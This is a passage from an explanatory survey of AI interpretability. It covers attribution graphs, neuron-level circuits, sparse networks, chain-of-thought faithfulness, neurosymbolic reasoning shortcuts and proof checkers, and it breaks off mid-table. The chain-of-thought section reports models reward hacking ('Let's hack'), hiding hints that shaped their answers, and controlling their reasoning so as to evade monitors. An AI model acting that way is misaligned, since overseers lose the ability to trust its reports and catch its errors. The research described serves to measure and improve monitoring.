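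An attribution graph traces the local replacement model exactly, but it is only a hypothesis about the original model. It is more reliable about the steps it includes than about those it omits, because the known bias is towards skipping steps. The "Texas" step looks reliable because the transcoder included it and the swap worked in the original model. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful. It may be a shortcut in Claude, as Lindsey and colleagues thought, or an artifact of the transcoder.

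### Tracing the neurons themselves

Researchers would not need a transcoder if they could trace the original neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing neurons works better than most had assumed. Earlier comparisons had used the output of each MLP, where a final step has already mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly, with every other MLP neuron held at its average value.

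They also repeated the Dallas example. Their program found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions and sorted those into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's answer. There were no error nodes, because every neuron belonged to the original model.

Superposition remained. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responded mainly to Houston. A neuron can help represent many concepts and still have a clear role on one prompt, but its label may not describe that role.

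*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program by the same researchers that automates the labelling. The program records which words of the prompt activate each neuron and which output words the neuron promotes. It groups neurons with similar records, although people still have to choose the number of groups. A language model writes a description of each group, and another model tries to predict the records from the description alone. On questions about state capitals, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on the output averaged 0.81 for the automatic descriptions and 0.65 for those written by people. Both kinds of description predicted the words that activated a group about equally well.

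### Networks trained to be sparse

Another option is to train a network that is easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models to write Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

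One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of mark, single or double, that had opened it. The complete circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark.
2. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
3. In a later layer, attention uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
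4. The model prints the matching mark.

Here the explanation includes attention and has no error nodes or replacement model. The model could still do the task when the researchers held everything outside the circuit at its average value, but it mostly failed when they removed the circuit.

The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. The model decided how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

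Most of a sparse network still has no such explanation. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed weights one at a time, had a language model describe the texts on which each one mattered, and checked the descriptions on new text. The descriptions passed for about 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models, 10 per cent in another sparse model, and 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones.

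Sparse networks are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. As an alternative, they trained a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" to translate between the two at each layer. The results are preliminary, and the sparse network would again be a replacement, so researchers would have to check its steps against the original's.

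## Written chains of thought as a record of reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it without a transcoder or a specially trained network. A model asked about the jar of beans might write that beans are low in acid, that a low-acid food kept at room temperature is high-risk, and that the jar therefore needs a pressure canner. This text looks almost the same as the trace from the three-rule program, but *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects to treating it as such a trace. It estimates that, of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought, 244 also presented them as a way to make models interpretable.

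### How a model comes to write its steps

An inference engine's trace is a by-product. When the engine applies Rule 1, separate code records that it did so, and deleting the record afterwards would not change the advice. A language model uses each word it writes as input for the next, so every written step can affect later steps and the answer. The chain can therefore be part of the reasoning as well as a record of it. But a written step such as "beans are low in acid" does not necessarily match what the network computed to write it.

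Training also shapes the text. Reasoning models get extra training by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the score normally depends only on the final answer. A chain can therefore contain things that would lower the score if they appeared in the answer. For example, some models have written "Let's hack" in their chains before exploiting a flaw in a test.

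### Planting a hint

One common test of faithfulness is to ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In the best-known version, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six types of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

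*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint only moved that option to the top of the list, and Young left it out of the main results because it changed few answers. The other five hints changed 10,276 answers.

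Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. A separate procedure counted any chain containing certain key phrases as acknowledging the hint, and three other models voted on the rest.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the other procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
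| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude's count, the overall rate was 69.7 per cent. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do consistently better.

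These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, almost twice its score in Chen's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge's definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed. The two figures for the professor also differ widely, probably because many chains mentioned the professor and then gave other reasons for the answer.

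Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain may be incomplete rather than unfaithful when it omits a hint. They had three small models write many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 chains would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance rose to almost 90 per cent in one model but stayed below 50 per cent in the other two. For a hint in tags, it barely rose. A user normally reads only one chain, so a possible mention in another is little help.

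Their other finding, that unmentioned hints can still affect the answer through the text, is a stronger objection. The professor's opinion might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for option C and then choose C because of that argument. The chain would not mention the opinion, but the answer would still depend on what the model wrote.

### Cutting and editing the chain

Researchers can test that dependence directly by cutting the chain short and making the model answer at once. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) scores a chain of T tokens (words or word fragments) as

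CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigns to its answer after one token of the chain, p₂ after two, and p_T after the whole chain. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two probabilities differ. If the probability stays at 95 per cent throughout, every term is zero and the chain apparently made no difference.

The early steps of a chain of thought can affect a model's answer even when the later ones do not. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models typically settle on an answer after several tentative ones, often in a single step and well before the chain ends. The remaining steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping once the model had settled shortened chains by up to 55 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy.

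Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, edited individual steps instead. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers, and put its usual working into a standard form for 256 sums. For 111 + 435, the working includes

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

The researchers changed a digit, for instance turning 511 + 30 into 611 + 30, and checked whether the model wrote 641 next. On average, the next number reflected the edit only 39.3 per cent of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the finished sum, it copied an altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

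They also let the model continue writing after an edit, and read 60 of the results. In 73.3 per cent, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 3.3 per cent, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In the rest, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. One chain compensated for the error by rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325.

These results suggest that the model's answers often don't depend on its written working, but the edits themselves may have caused this. Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns during unedited sums, then imposed them while the model processed an edited step. For the step they studied most closely, the share of answers that followed the edit rose from 21.1 to 73.3 per cent. Patterns from other edited sums gave only 14.7 per cent, so the rise did not come simply from imposing a pattern. The model probably uses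 this step in ordinary sums but relies on it less when it contains an error. The evidence comes from easy addition, and other tasks may differ.

Redundancy can also hide a step's influence, as it could when Debrief removed facts one at a time. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could often recover the correct answer from the rest of the chain after researchers interfered with an important step.

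Even when an edit changes the answer, the model may not have done its reasoning in the edited step. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, put errors into the last third of worked solutions to school maths problems and gave them to a small model. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the line stating the answer before making the same kind of edit, accuracy fell by 4 points, because the model had mostly been copying that line. The largest model tested almost never followed a wrong answer line after correct working.

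### Checking the text against the circuit

Attribution graphs offer a way to check a model's written reasoning against its internal computation. In one case, Claude's explanation of a sum described carrying the 1, but the attribution graph contained no such step.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, automated a comparison of this kind. Their program picks a few informative words in each sentence of a chain and builds a small attribution graph for them. It then measures how much the relationships among these graphs differ from those among the sentences, and treats a large difference as a sign of unfaithfulness.

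The method outperformed earlier detectors on four sets of labelled chains. But the labels were based on observable signs of unfaithfulness, because nobody has a complete record of what the models computed. The graphs also describe a transcoder's approximation of the model, which may introduce errors. The method gives a single score for the whole chain, so a reader can't use it to identify which sentences to distrust.

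### What a model has to write down

The best argument for relying on chains of thought comes from how the networks are designed. In a single run, information passes through the layers in one direction, so the number of layers limits how many steps the network can perform in sequence. A late layer's result can get back to an early layer only as a written word. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a long enough calculation has to pass through the text. The chain then works like the jar program's store of facts, which had to contain "the food is low in acid" before Rule 2 could apply.

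This guarantees that the text carries some of the computation, but it may not carry all of it, and people may not be able to understand it. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable by default because models learn from human writing. They also note that models often write out reasoning they could have done without text, though this tendency is less dependable.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models maths problems that they had failed all ten times they tried, along with clues to the answers. To decode one clue, a model had to count the characters in a line of mock Latin and add 4,002. When models could not decode a clue without writing out their reasoning, only 3 of 21,272 chains plausibly omitted both the decoding and any mention of the clue.

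METR counted a chain as faithful if it showed the calculations, even if it misstated where they came from. Given the clue "7 + 8 * 2", a chain could attribute the multiplication to a dream and still pass. When METR counted chains as faithful only if they mentioned the clue, they were not reliably faithful, even for difficult clues. The chains were therefore much better evidence of what the model calculated than of why.

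A monitor may not need more than that. METR gave another model the problem, the solver's chain and its answer, but not the clue. The second model detected 99.3 per cent of the cases in which the solver had used a clue, and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the others. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues consistently, and that prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often.

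*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) found a similar pattern in 11 models, several of them much newer. Dhoot and Hao measured how much more often a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint than it chose that answer with no hint. With simple hints, the difference was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5. With hints that required a calculation, it was at most 5 points for every model. But models differ in which calculations they need to write out. Most could not multiply large numbers without writing, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could.

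### Reconstruction, canned text or trace?

When a model could have answered without a chain of thought, the chain it writes may resemble a reconstructive explanation from Rex, which started with a conclusion and built a plausible line of reasoning to it. The rewritten sum with 500 − 325 looks like an example. Arguments that lead to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint also look like examples, although they may help to produce the answer, which Rex's explanations never did.

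When a model needs to write out intermediate steps to reach its answer, its chain of thought is closer to an expert system's trace. The jar program's table listed each result and the rule that produced it. A chain may list the results that later steps use, but it doesn't show the process that led from one to the next, which is in the model's weights. Even if the chain states a rule, such as "low-acid food needs a pressure canner", the model may not have applied it.

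Canned text is a poorer match for chains of thought, because a model writes a new chain for each case. But chains can share the fault Swartout found in canned text, which stayed the same when programmers changed the code. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that made models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Training had changed what the models did without a matching change in how they explained it.

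### Training pressure on the text

Developers may also want to train the chain itself, to make it shorter or remove offensive content. Korbak and colleagues warn that this could make the chain less faithful. Even training on the answer alone can affect the chain, because the same weights produce both.

Rewarding models for passing a faithfulness test can also backfire. *CRoS* (2026) reports that when researchers rewarded models for chains that led to a different answer when cut short, the models wrote shorter chains with less useful information. A model with little useful information has to guess, and removing part of the chain easily changes its guess, so it scores well on the test.

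Another worry is that models could learn to control what their chains of thought reveal. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated their poor control as reassuring. By September their control had improved. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of tests with medium-length chains, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

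OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text and suggested that the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which is consistent with the argument from necessity.

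Models can do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more unwritten reasoning as they get better at predicting text in their initial training. Some changes to network design have the same effect. OpenAI expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

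Further training may restore some of the information that chains lose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards chains for being informative about the model's output. It made chains easier to monitor in three sets of models whose chains had become less informative, including one trained to evade a monitor. However, a chain could earn this reward by helping a reader predict what the model will do without describing how the model does it, just as the surrogate for the jars predicted the network's advice from the wrong fact.

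## Learned components that supply facts to a logical reasoner

A chain of thought is hard to trust as a trace because the same network does the reasoning and writes the text. A neurosymbolic system, which combines a learned component with explicit logical or rule-based inference, can leave the reasoning to a separate program. In one common design, a neural network turns an image or text into symbols, such as "there is a red light", and an inference engine applies rules to them. The engine can record every rule it uses, as MYCIN did. The network handles only the tasks that nobody can write good rules for, such as recognising a red light in a photograph.

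### Adding two handwritten digits

*DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced one of the best-known languages for building such systems, an extension of Prolog in which a neural network can supply facts. In a standard test, the system is given two images of handwritten digits and has to give their sum. Its training examples include the correct sums but don't label the individual digits.

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, used a two-line program to add the digits shown in two images. One line uses a neural network to give the probability that an image shows each digit from 0 to 9. The other defines the sum as i + j if the images show i and j. The network therefore has to learn to read digits but not to add them.

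The probability of a sum s is a total over every pair of digits that could produce it:

P(s) = Σ p₁(i) × p₂(j), for all i and j with i + j = s

Here p₁(i) is the probability that the first image shows i, and p₂(j) the probability that the second shows j. Suppose the images show 0 and 1. Partway through training, the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being 0 and 0.1 of being 1. For the second image it gives 0.2 and 0.6. To calculate the probability that the sum is 1, the engine works backward from the sum and finds only two pairs that fit, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0:

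P(1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50

The correct sum is 1, so training should raise this figure. Increasing the first image's probability of being 0 by 0.01 would raise P(1) by 0.006, while the same increase for 1 would raise it by only 0.002. The error on the sum thus pushes the network mainly towards reading the image as 0, though nobody has told it that the image shows a 0. For each weight θ in the network, the training program calculates

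dL/dθ = dL/dP × Σ (dP/dp) × (dp/dθ)

where L is the error, P is the probability of the correct sum, and the total runs over the network's probabilities p for both images. Each fraction is the rate at which the upper quantity changes with the lower one. The logic program supplies dP/dp. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how a network's outputs change with its weights, supplies dp/dθ. Gradient descent then uses the result to adjust each weight.

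After training on 30,000 pairs, DeepProbLog gave the right sum for 97.2 per cent of new pairs. An ordinary network that also had to learn addition scored 93.5 per cent. With 300 training pairs, DeepProbLog scored 67.2 per cent and the ordinary network 23.6 per cent. Without further training, the digit reader scored 93.4 per cent in a program for adding two-digit numbers. For longer numbers, *DeepProofLog* (2025) adds one column at a time and carries, as people do on paper.

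A trace of one answer might record that the first image shows 0, that the second shows 1, and that the sum is therefore 1 by the addition rule. Anyone can check these statements against the images. The trace does not include how the network recognised the 0, and that step is as hard to follow as in any other network.

### The right sum from the wrong digits

Training rewards the network for correct sums, but wrong digits can also add up to a correct sum. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, studied a version of the task with only the digits 0 to 4 and four training sums:

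0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6

To get 0 + 0 right, the network has to read 0 correctly, and it then has to read 1 correctly to get 0 + 1 right. The other two sums allow three different readings of 2, 3 and 4:

| Images | Correct reading | Wrong reading A | Wrong reading B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 (in training) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 2 and 4 (in training) | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
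| 3 and 4 (not in training) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

All three readings get every training sum right, so more examples of the same four sums would not rule any of them out. Readings A and B are reasoning shortcuts, which Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* as ways of assigning concepts to inputs that fit the training data as well as possible but do not match the true concepts.

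Under reading A, the trace for images of 2 and 4 records the first image as 3, the second as 3, and the sum as 6. The rule and the answer are correct and the inference is valid, but both premises are false. The trace is still faithful, because the system added 3 and 3. A test of faithfulness would therefore miss this error, though it would catch Claude's false account of carrying the 1.

The failure is in grounding, the link between a symbol and what it is meant to stand for. The programmer chose the name "3", but training determined which images the network would call 3. In MYCIN's rules, by contrast, a term such as "rod-shaped" meant whatever the physicians who wrote and used the rules took it to mean.

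The same failure could be dangerous in a car. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with the rule that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights will still make the car stop at the right times. But if a passenger asks why it stopped, the system will cite a red light on a street that has none. Training the network on photographs of every combination of lights and pedestrians would not correct this, because the rule makes the car stop for either one.

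If engineers put the same network in an ambulance, with a new rule that it may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive at a pedestrian whom the network had classified as a red light. This could happen even if the engineers had a correct mathematical proof that the ambulance always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true, because the misclassified pedestrian would not make that symbol true.

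### How often it happens

Manhaeve and colleagues had already encountered this problem. In one test, they trained two networks on pictures of two coins, labelled only "same" or "different". Of 100 runs, 11 learned the intended meanings and 33 learned another solution that fitted the labels equally well, such as swapping heads and tails. The other 56 found no solution. In another test, the system was given three images and only the fact that the third showed the sum of the other two. Without a correction, it soon read every image as 0, which fits because 0 + 0 = 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats such trivial solutions as a separate kind of shortcut.

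Later experiments compared DeepProbLog's final answers with the concepts it used to reach them. The F1 scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and missed cases and false alarms both lower them.

| Task | Measure | Final answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four sums above | Accuracy | At least 90% | About 43% |
| 16 digit pairs, all even or all odd | F1 | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Driving decisions from dashcam images | F1 | 71.4 | 39.4 |

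Accuracy was barely above zero on sums of the numbers 0 to 4 that were not among the four in training. The driving images came from real streets, and the system had to infer 21 concepts, such as whether the road was clear.

These digit tasks left out many pairs on purpose. Marconato and colleagues also trained DeepProbLog on all 100 pairs. When the network could look at both images together, 96.7 per cent of the near-perfect runs still used a shortcut, but none did when it had to read each image separately. The sums rule out shortcuts in the separate case. For example, two images of a 4 add up to 8, and a network that reads each image in the same way can get 8 only by reading both as 4. The original DeepProbLog program also read the images separately, so its 97.2 per cent probably reflects correct reading. A photograph of a street is harder to divide into separate concepts.

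Some related methods do not even produce a trace. The Semantic Loss uses the rules only during training, to penalise a network for breaking them, and the trained network then answers without them. On the even and odd digits, it scored 99.3 for sums but 0.2 for digits.

People who only need correct decisions in familiar conditions may not mind a shortcut, because it doesn't make those decisions worse. But the shortcut matters a great deal to anyone who reads the explanation or wants to use the network with new rules.

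### Labels, extra tasks and doubt

The most direct remedy is to have people label the concepts in some training examples. In the driving task, this raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the decision score from 71.4 to 68.2. On the even and odd digits, labels alone left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.1. Adding a penalty for using some digits much more than others raised it to 88.0. Labels are expensive, and ruling out every shortcut can require labels for every possible combination of concepts.

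Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. If the system in the four-sum example also had to multiply, reading A would give 3 × 3 = 9 instead of 8 for the images of 2 and 4, and reading B would give 4 × 1 = 4 instead of 6 for the images of 2 and 3. Only the correct reading would fit both tasks. In a similar experiment, the concept score was 0.0 with addition alone, 37.6 with multiplication alone and 99.8 with both.

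The extra task has to be well chosen. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, in which the system also has to output whether the first digit is larger. A network that reads 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, and 3 and 2 as 4 and 1, still gets both sums and both comparisons right. Sometimes a single extra example is enough to rule out misreadings. In the four-sum task, adding 2 + 2 = 4 would determine the reading of 2, and the readings of 3 and 4 would follow.

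BEARS, the method in the 2024 paper, is designed to lower the system's confidence in the concepts that shortcuts affect, without removing the shortcuts. It trains several networks, usually five to ten, rewarding each for correct sums and for identifying the digits differently from the others, and then averages their outputs. If three networks had learned the three readings in the table, their average for an image of a 2 would give 2, 3 and 4 a probability of one-third each. A user would then know not to rely on that line of the trace.

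BEARS reduced the average gap between DeepProbLog's confidence in its digit predictions and their accuracy from 69 percentage points to 37. In the driving task, the gap fell from 84 points to 58, which still left the system far overconfident. BEARS also gave very uncertain predictions for the digit 1, even though, as *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) notes, the four sums determine it.

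A system's uncertainty can at least help reduce the number of labels it needs. In a task about coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues requested labels for the objects about which the system was least certain. Concept accuracy rose above 90 per cent after 50 requests with BEARS, but levelled off at about 75 per cent without it, which was no better than choosing objects at random.

Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. One program estimates how many a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives a way to check whether a task allows any, but proves that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for every task.

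None of this has solved the problem outside small tests. The August 2026 version of Marconato and colleagues' overview compares ten remedies. Researchers had tried only four of them, including concept labels, on the driving data, and none of the four prevented all shortcuts. The overview describes finding an effective remedy that doesn't need heavy labelling as an open problem.

### Translating text for a solver

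Language models can serve the same role for text. The model translates a passage into facts or rules in a formal language, and a program called a solver works out what follows from them. Because the model has already been trained on ordinary language, it is less likely than an untrained digit reader to assign arbitrary meanings to symbols such as "fever", but it can still mistranslate the passage.

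Suppose a cook types "green beans with a splash of vinegar" into a version of the jar program that uses a language model to read the message. The model records the food as pickled instead of a plain vegetable. Rule 1 does not apply, so the program does not recommend a pressure canner, even though a splash of vinegar does not make the beans safe. A solver will reject a statement with a syntax error, but it cannot detect a well-formed statement that misrepresents the text.

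In *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, Sim and Chen (2025) call neurosymbolic reasoning a "less visible field". One small example is McCoy, which Gemou and Lamprou (2025) describe in *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis Using Large Language Models*. A language model translates medical literature into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy all the rules. Given a patient's symptoms from a public data set, the solver produces a diagnosis and a tree of the rules behind it.

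McCoy's accuracy was 95 per cent for chickenpox and 100 per cent for pneumonia and the common cold. Gemou and Lamprou do not report how many patients they tested, or how often McCoy gave one of these diagnoses to someone with a different illness. The rules require at least one diagnosis and let the solver assume missing symptoms, though as few as possible, so McCoy would apparently diagnose a healthy person with an illness.

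They did not measure translation errors either, but their printed trace for a chickenpox patient contains a clear one. In simplified form, part of it reads:

- The patient has chickenpox, partly because of a high fever.
  - The patient has a high fever, because mild fever is linked to high fever.
    - The patient has a mild fever, because loss of appetite is linked to mild fever.
      - The patient has lost their appetite.

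McCoy thus inferred that someone had a high fever from their lack of appetite. Gemou and Lamprou write that one symptom *may* lead to another, but under their rule, a patient who has one symptom has every symptom linked to it. They had prompted the model for rules linking symptoms. MYCIN's experts could have attached a low certainty factor to such a link.

The diagnosis may well have been right, and the accuracy figures did not reveal the problem, but the trace made it easy to find. A physician could take the patient's temperature and reject the line about high fever, and a programmer could trace that line to a particular rule. Finding a comparable error inside a language model would require something like an attribution graph, if it were possible at all.

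### "You said so"

When a physician asked how MYCIN knew a bacterium's gram stain, the program replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the physician had answered. MYCIN's trace thus ended with a person who had seen the laboratory report, was responsible for whether "gramneg" described the bacterium correctly, and could check again. In DeepProbLog, the trace ends with a probability from a neural network. In McCoy, the symptoms came from a data set, but a language model had translated the medical literature into logical form.

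The people who supplied facts to expert systems could also get them wrong. MYCIN accepted John McCarthy's report of amniotic fluid from a male patient, and one user of the Digitalis Advisor was unsure what counted as "stable" kidney function. That user could ask Swartout what the term meant, but a network that has learned to label pedestrians as red lights gives no sign of uncertainty and will repeat the mistake in every similar scene.

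Developers could restore some of MYCIN's safeguard by displaying the image or sentence behind each fact, so that a person could confirm the fact before the engine used it. This would suit a physician reviewing a diagnosis, but a self-driving car has to brake before anyone could check whether it had detected a pedestrian or a red light.

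## Learned components that propose steps to a proof checker

In DeepProbLog and McCoy, a learned component supplied facts or rules, and the logical engine could not detect a false one. In other systems, an explicit program checks what the learned model proposes. This works especially well in mathematics, because a complete proof contains everything a program needs to check it.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

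A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which either is an axiom, definition or assumption, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule of logic. A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking such proofs. Most AI work on formal mathematics uses the proof assistant Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in 2013.

One of the examples de Moura uses to introduce Lean is the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. Lean first needs a definition: n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. In plain terms, the proof has three steps:

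1. By the definition, n = 2k + 1 for some k.
2. By algebra, n × n = (2k + 1)(2k + 1) = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.
3. This is twice a whole number plus 1, so by the definition n × n is odd.

For n = 7, k is 3 and the last expression gives 2 × 24 + 1 = 49. If someone wrote 2k² + k in step 2, Lean would reject the proof.

A proof step such as "by algebra" covers many smaller steps. A large part of Lean called the elaborator fills them in, and a small core called the kernel checks every one, so only the kernel has to be right. De Moura (2026) calls the elaborator "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The kernel should reject a bad step whether it came from the elaborator, a person or a language model.

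Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. It exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, and an unrelated bug let it past an older version of nanoda, a separately written checker. Lean's developers produced a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. The false proof needed a different bug to pass each checker, which is a good reason to run several up-to-date checkers on an important result.

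### AlphaGeometry: a guess among the deductions

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, solved geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It used its own symbolic engine instead of Lean. Like the jar program running forward, the engine applied rules to the given facts until it reached the goal or could deduce nothing new. If it got stuck, a language model proposed an extra point, and the engine resumed with the new facts the point provided.

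In the simplest published example, sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, and the system has to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too. The model proposed adding the midpoint of the third side:

| Line of the proof | Reason | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| AB = AC | Given | The problem |
| Let D be the midpoint of BC | None recorded | The language model |
| BD = DC | Definition of a midpoint | The engine |
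| Angle ABD = angle ACD | Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides (they share AD) | The engine |
| Angle ABC = angle ACB | D lies on BC | The engine |

A reader can trace every step of the proof to a reason except the model's choice of the midpoint D. The proof is valid without that reason, because every line segment has a midpoint and drawing it cannot make a false conclusion follow.

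The engine's traces supplied the training data. DeepMind generated random diagrams, had the engine deduce whatever it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. If a proof needed a point that the conclusion did not involve, that point became an example of a useful construction. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 past olympiad problems. It solved 18 with hand-written advice about constructions, and 25 with the language model instead.

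### AlphaProof: learning from accepted proofs

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, writes its proofs in Lean. Its training, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, works as follows:

1. A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, in many versions, producing about 80 million formal statements.
2. AlphaProof's network suggests the next step in a proof. A search program tries the most promising suggestions, and Lean returns what remains to be proved after each.
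3. The search continues until it finds a proof or a disproof, or runs out of time.
4. When Lean accepts a proof, training adjusts the network's weights to make the successful steps more likely. The improved network then attempts the problems again.

Mistranslations did little harm in training, because a misstated problem still gives the network something to prove or disprove. They would have mattered in the contest, so people translated the contest problems by hand. AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems from the 2024 olympiad, a silver-medal result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) credits this result to a combination of a language model and classic search.

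### The proofs of autumn 2026

Two years later, AI systems were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists three results from November in order of how well people had "digested" them:

| Result | Who proved it, with AI | What people could read |
|---|---|---|
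| The Euler equations for frictionless fluids can break down in finite time with no outside force | Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | A readable proof, with a Lean version |
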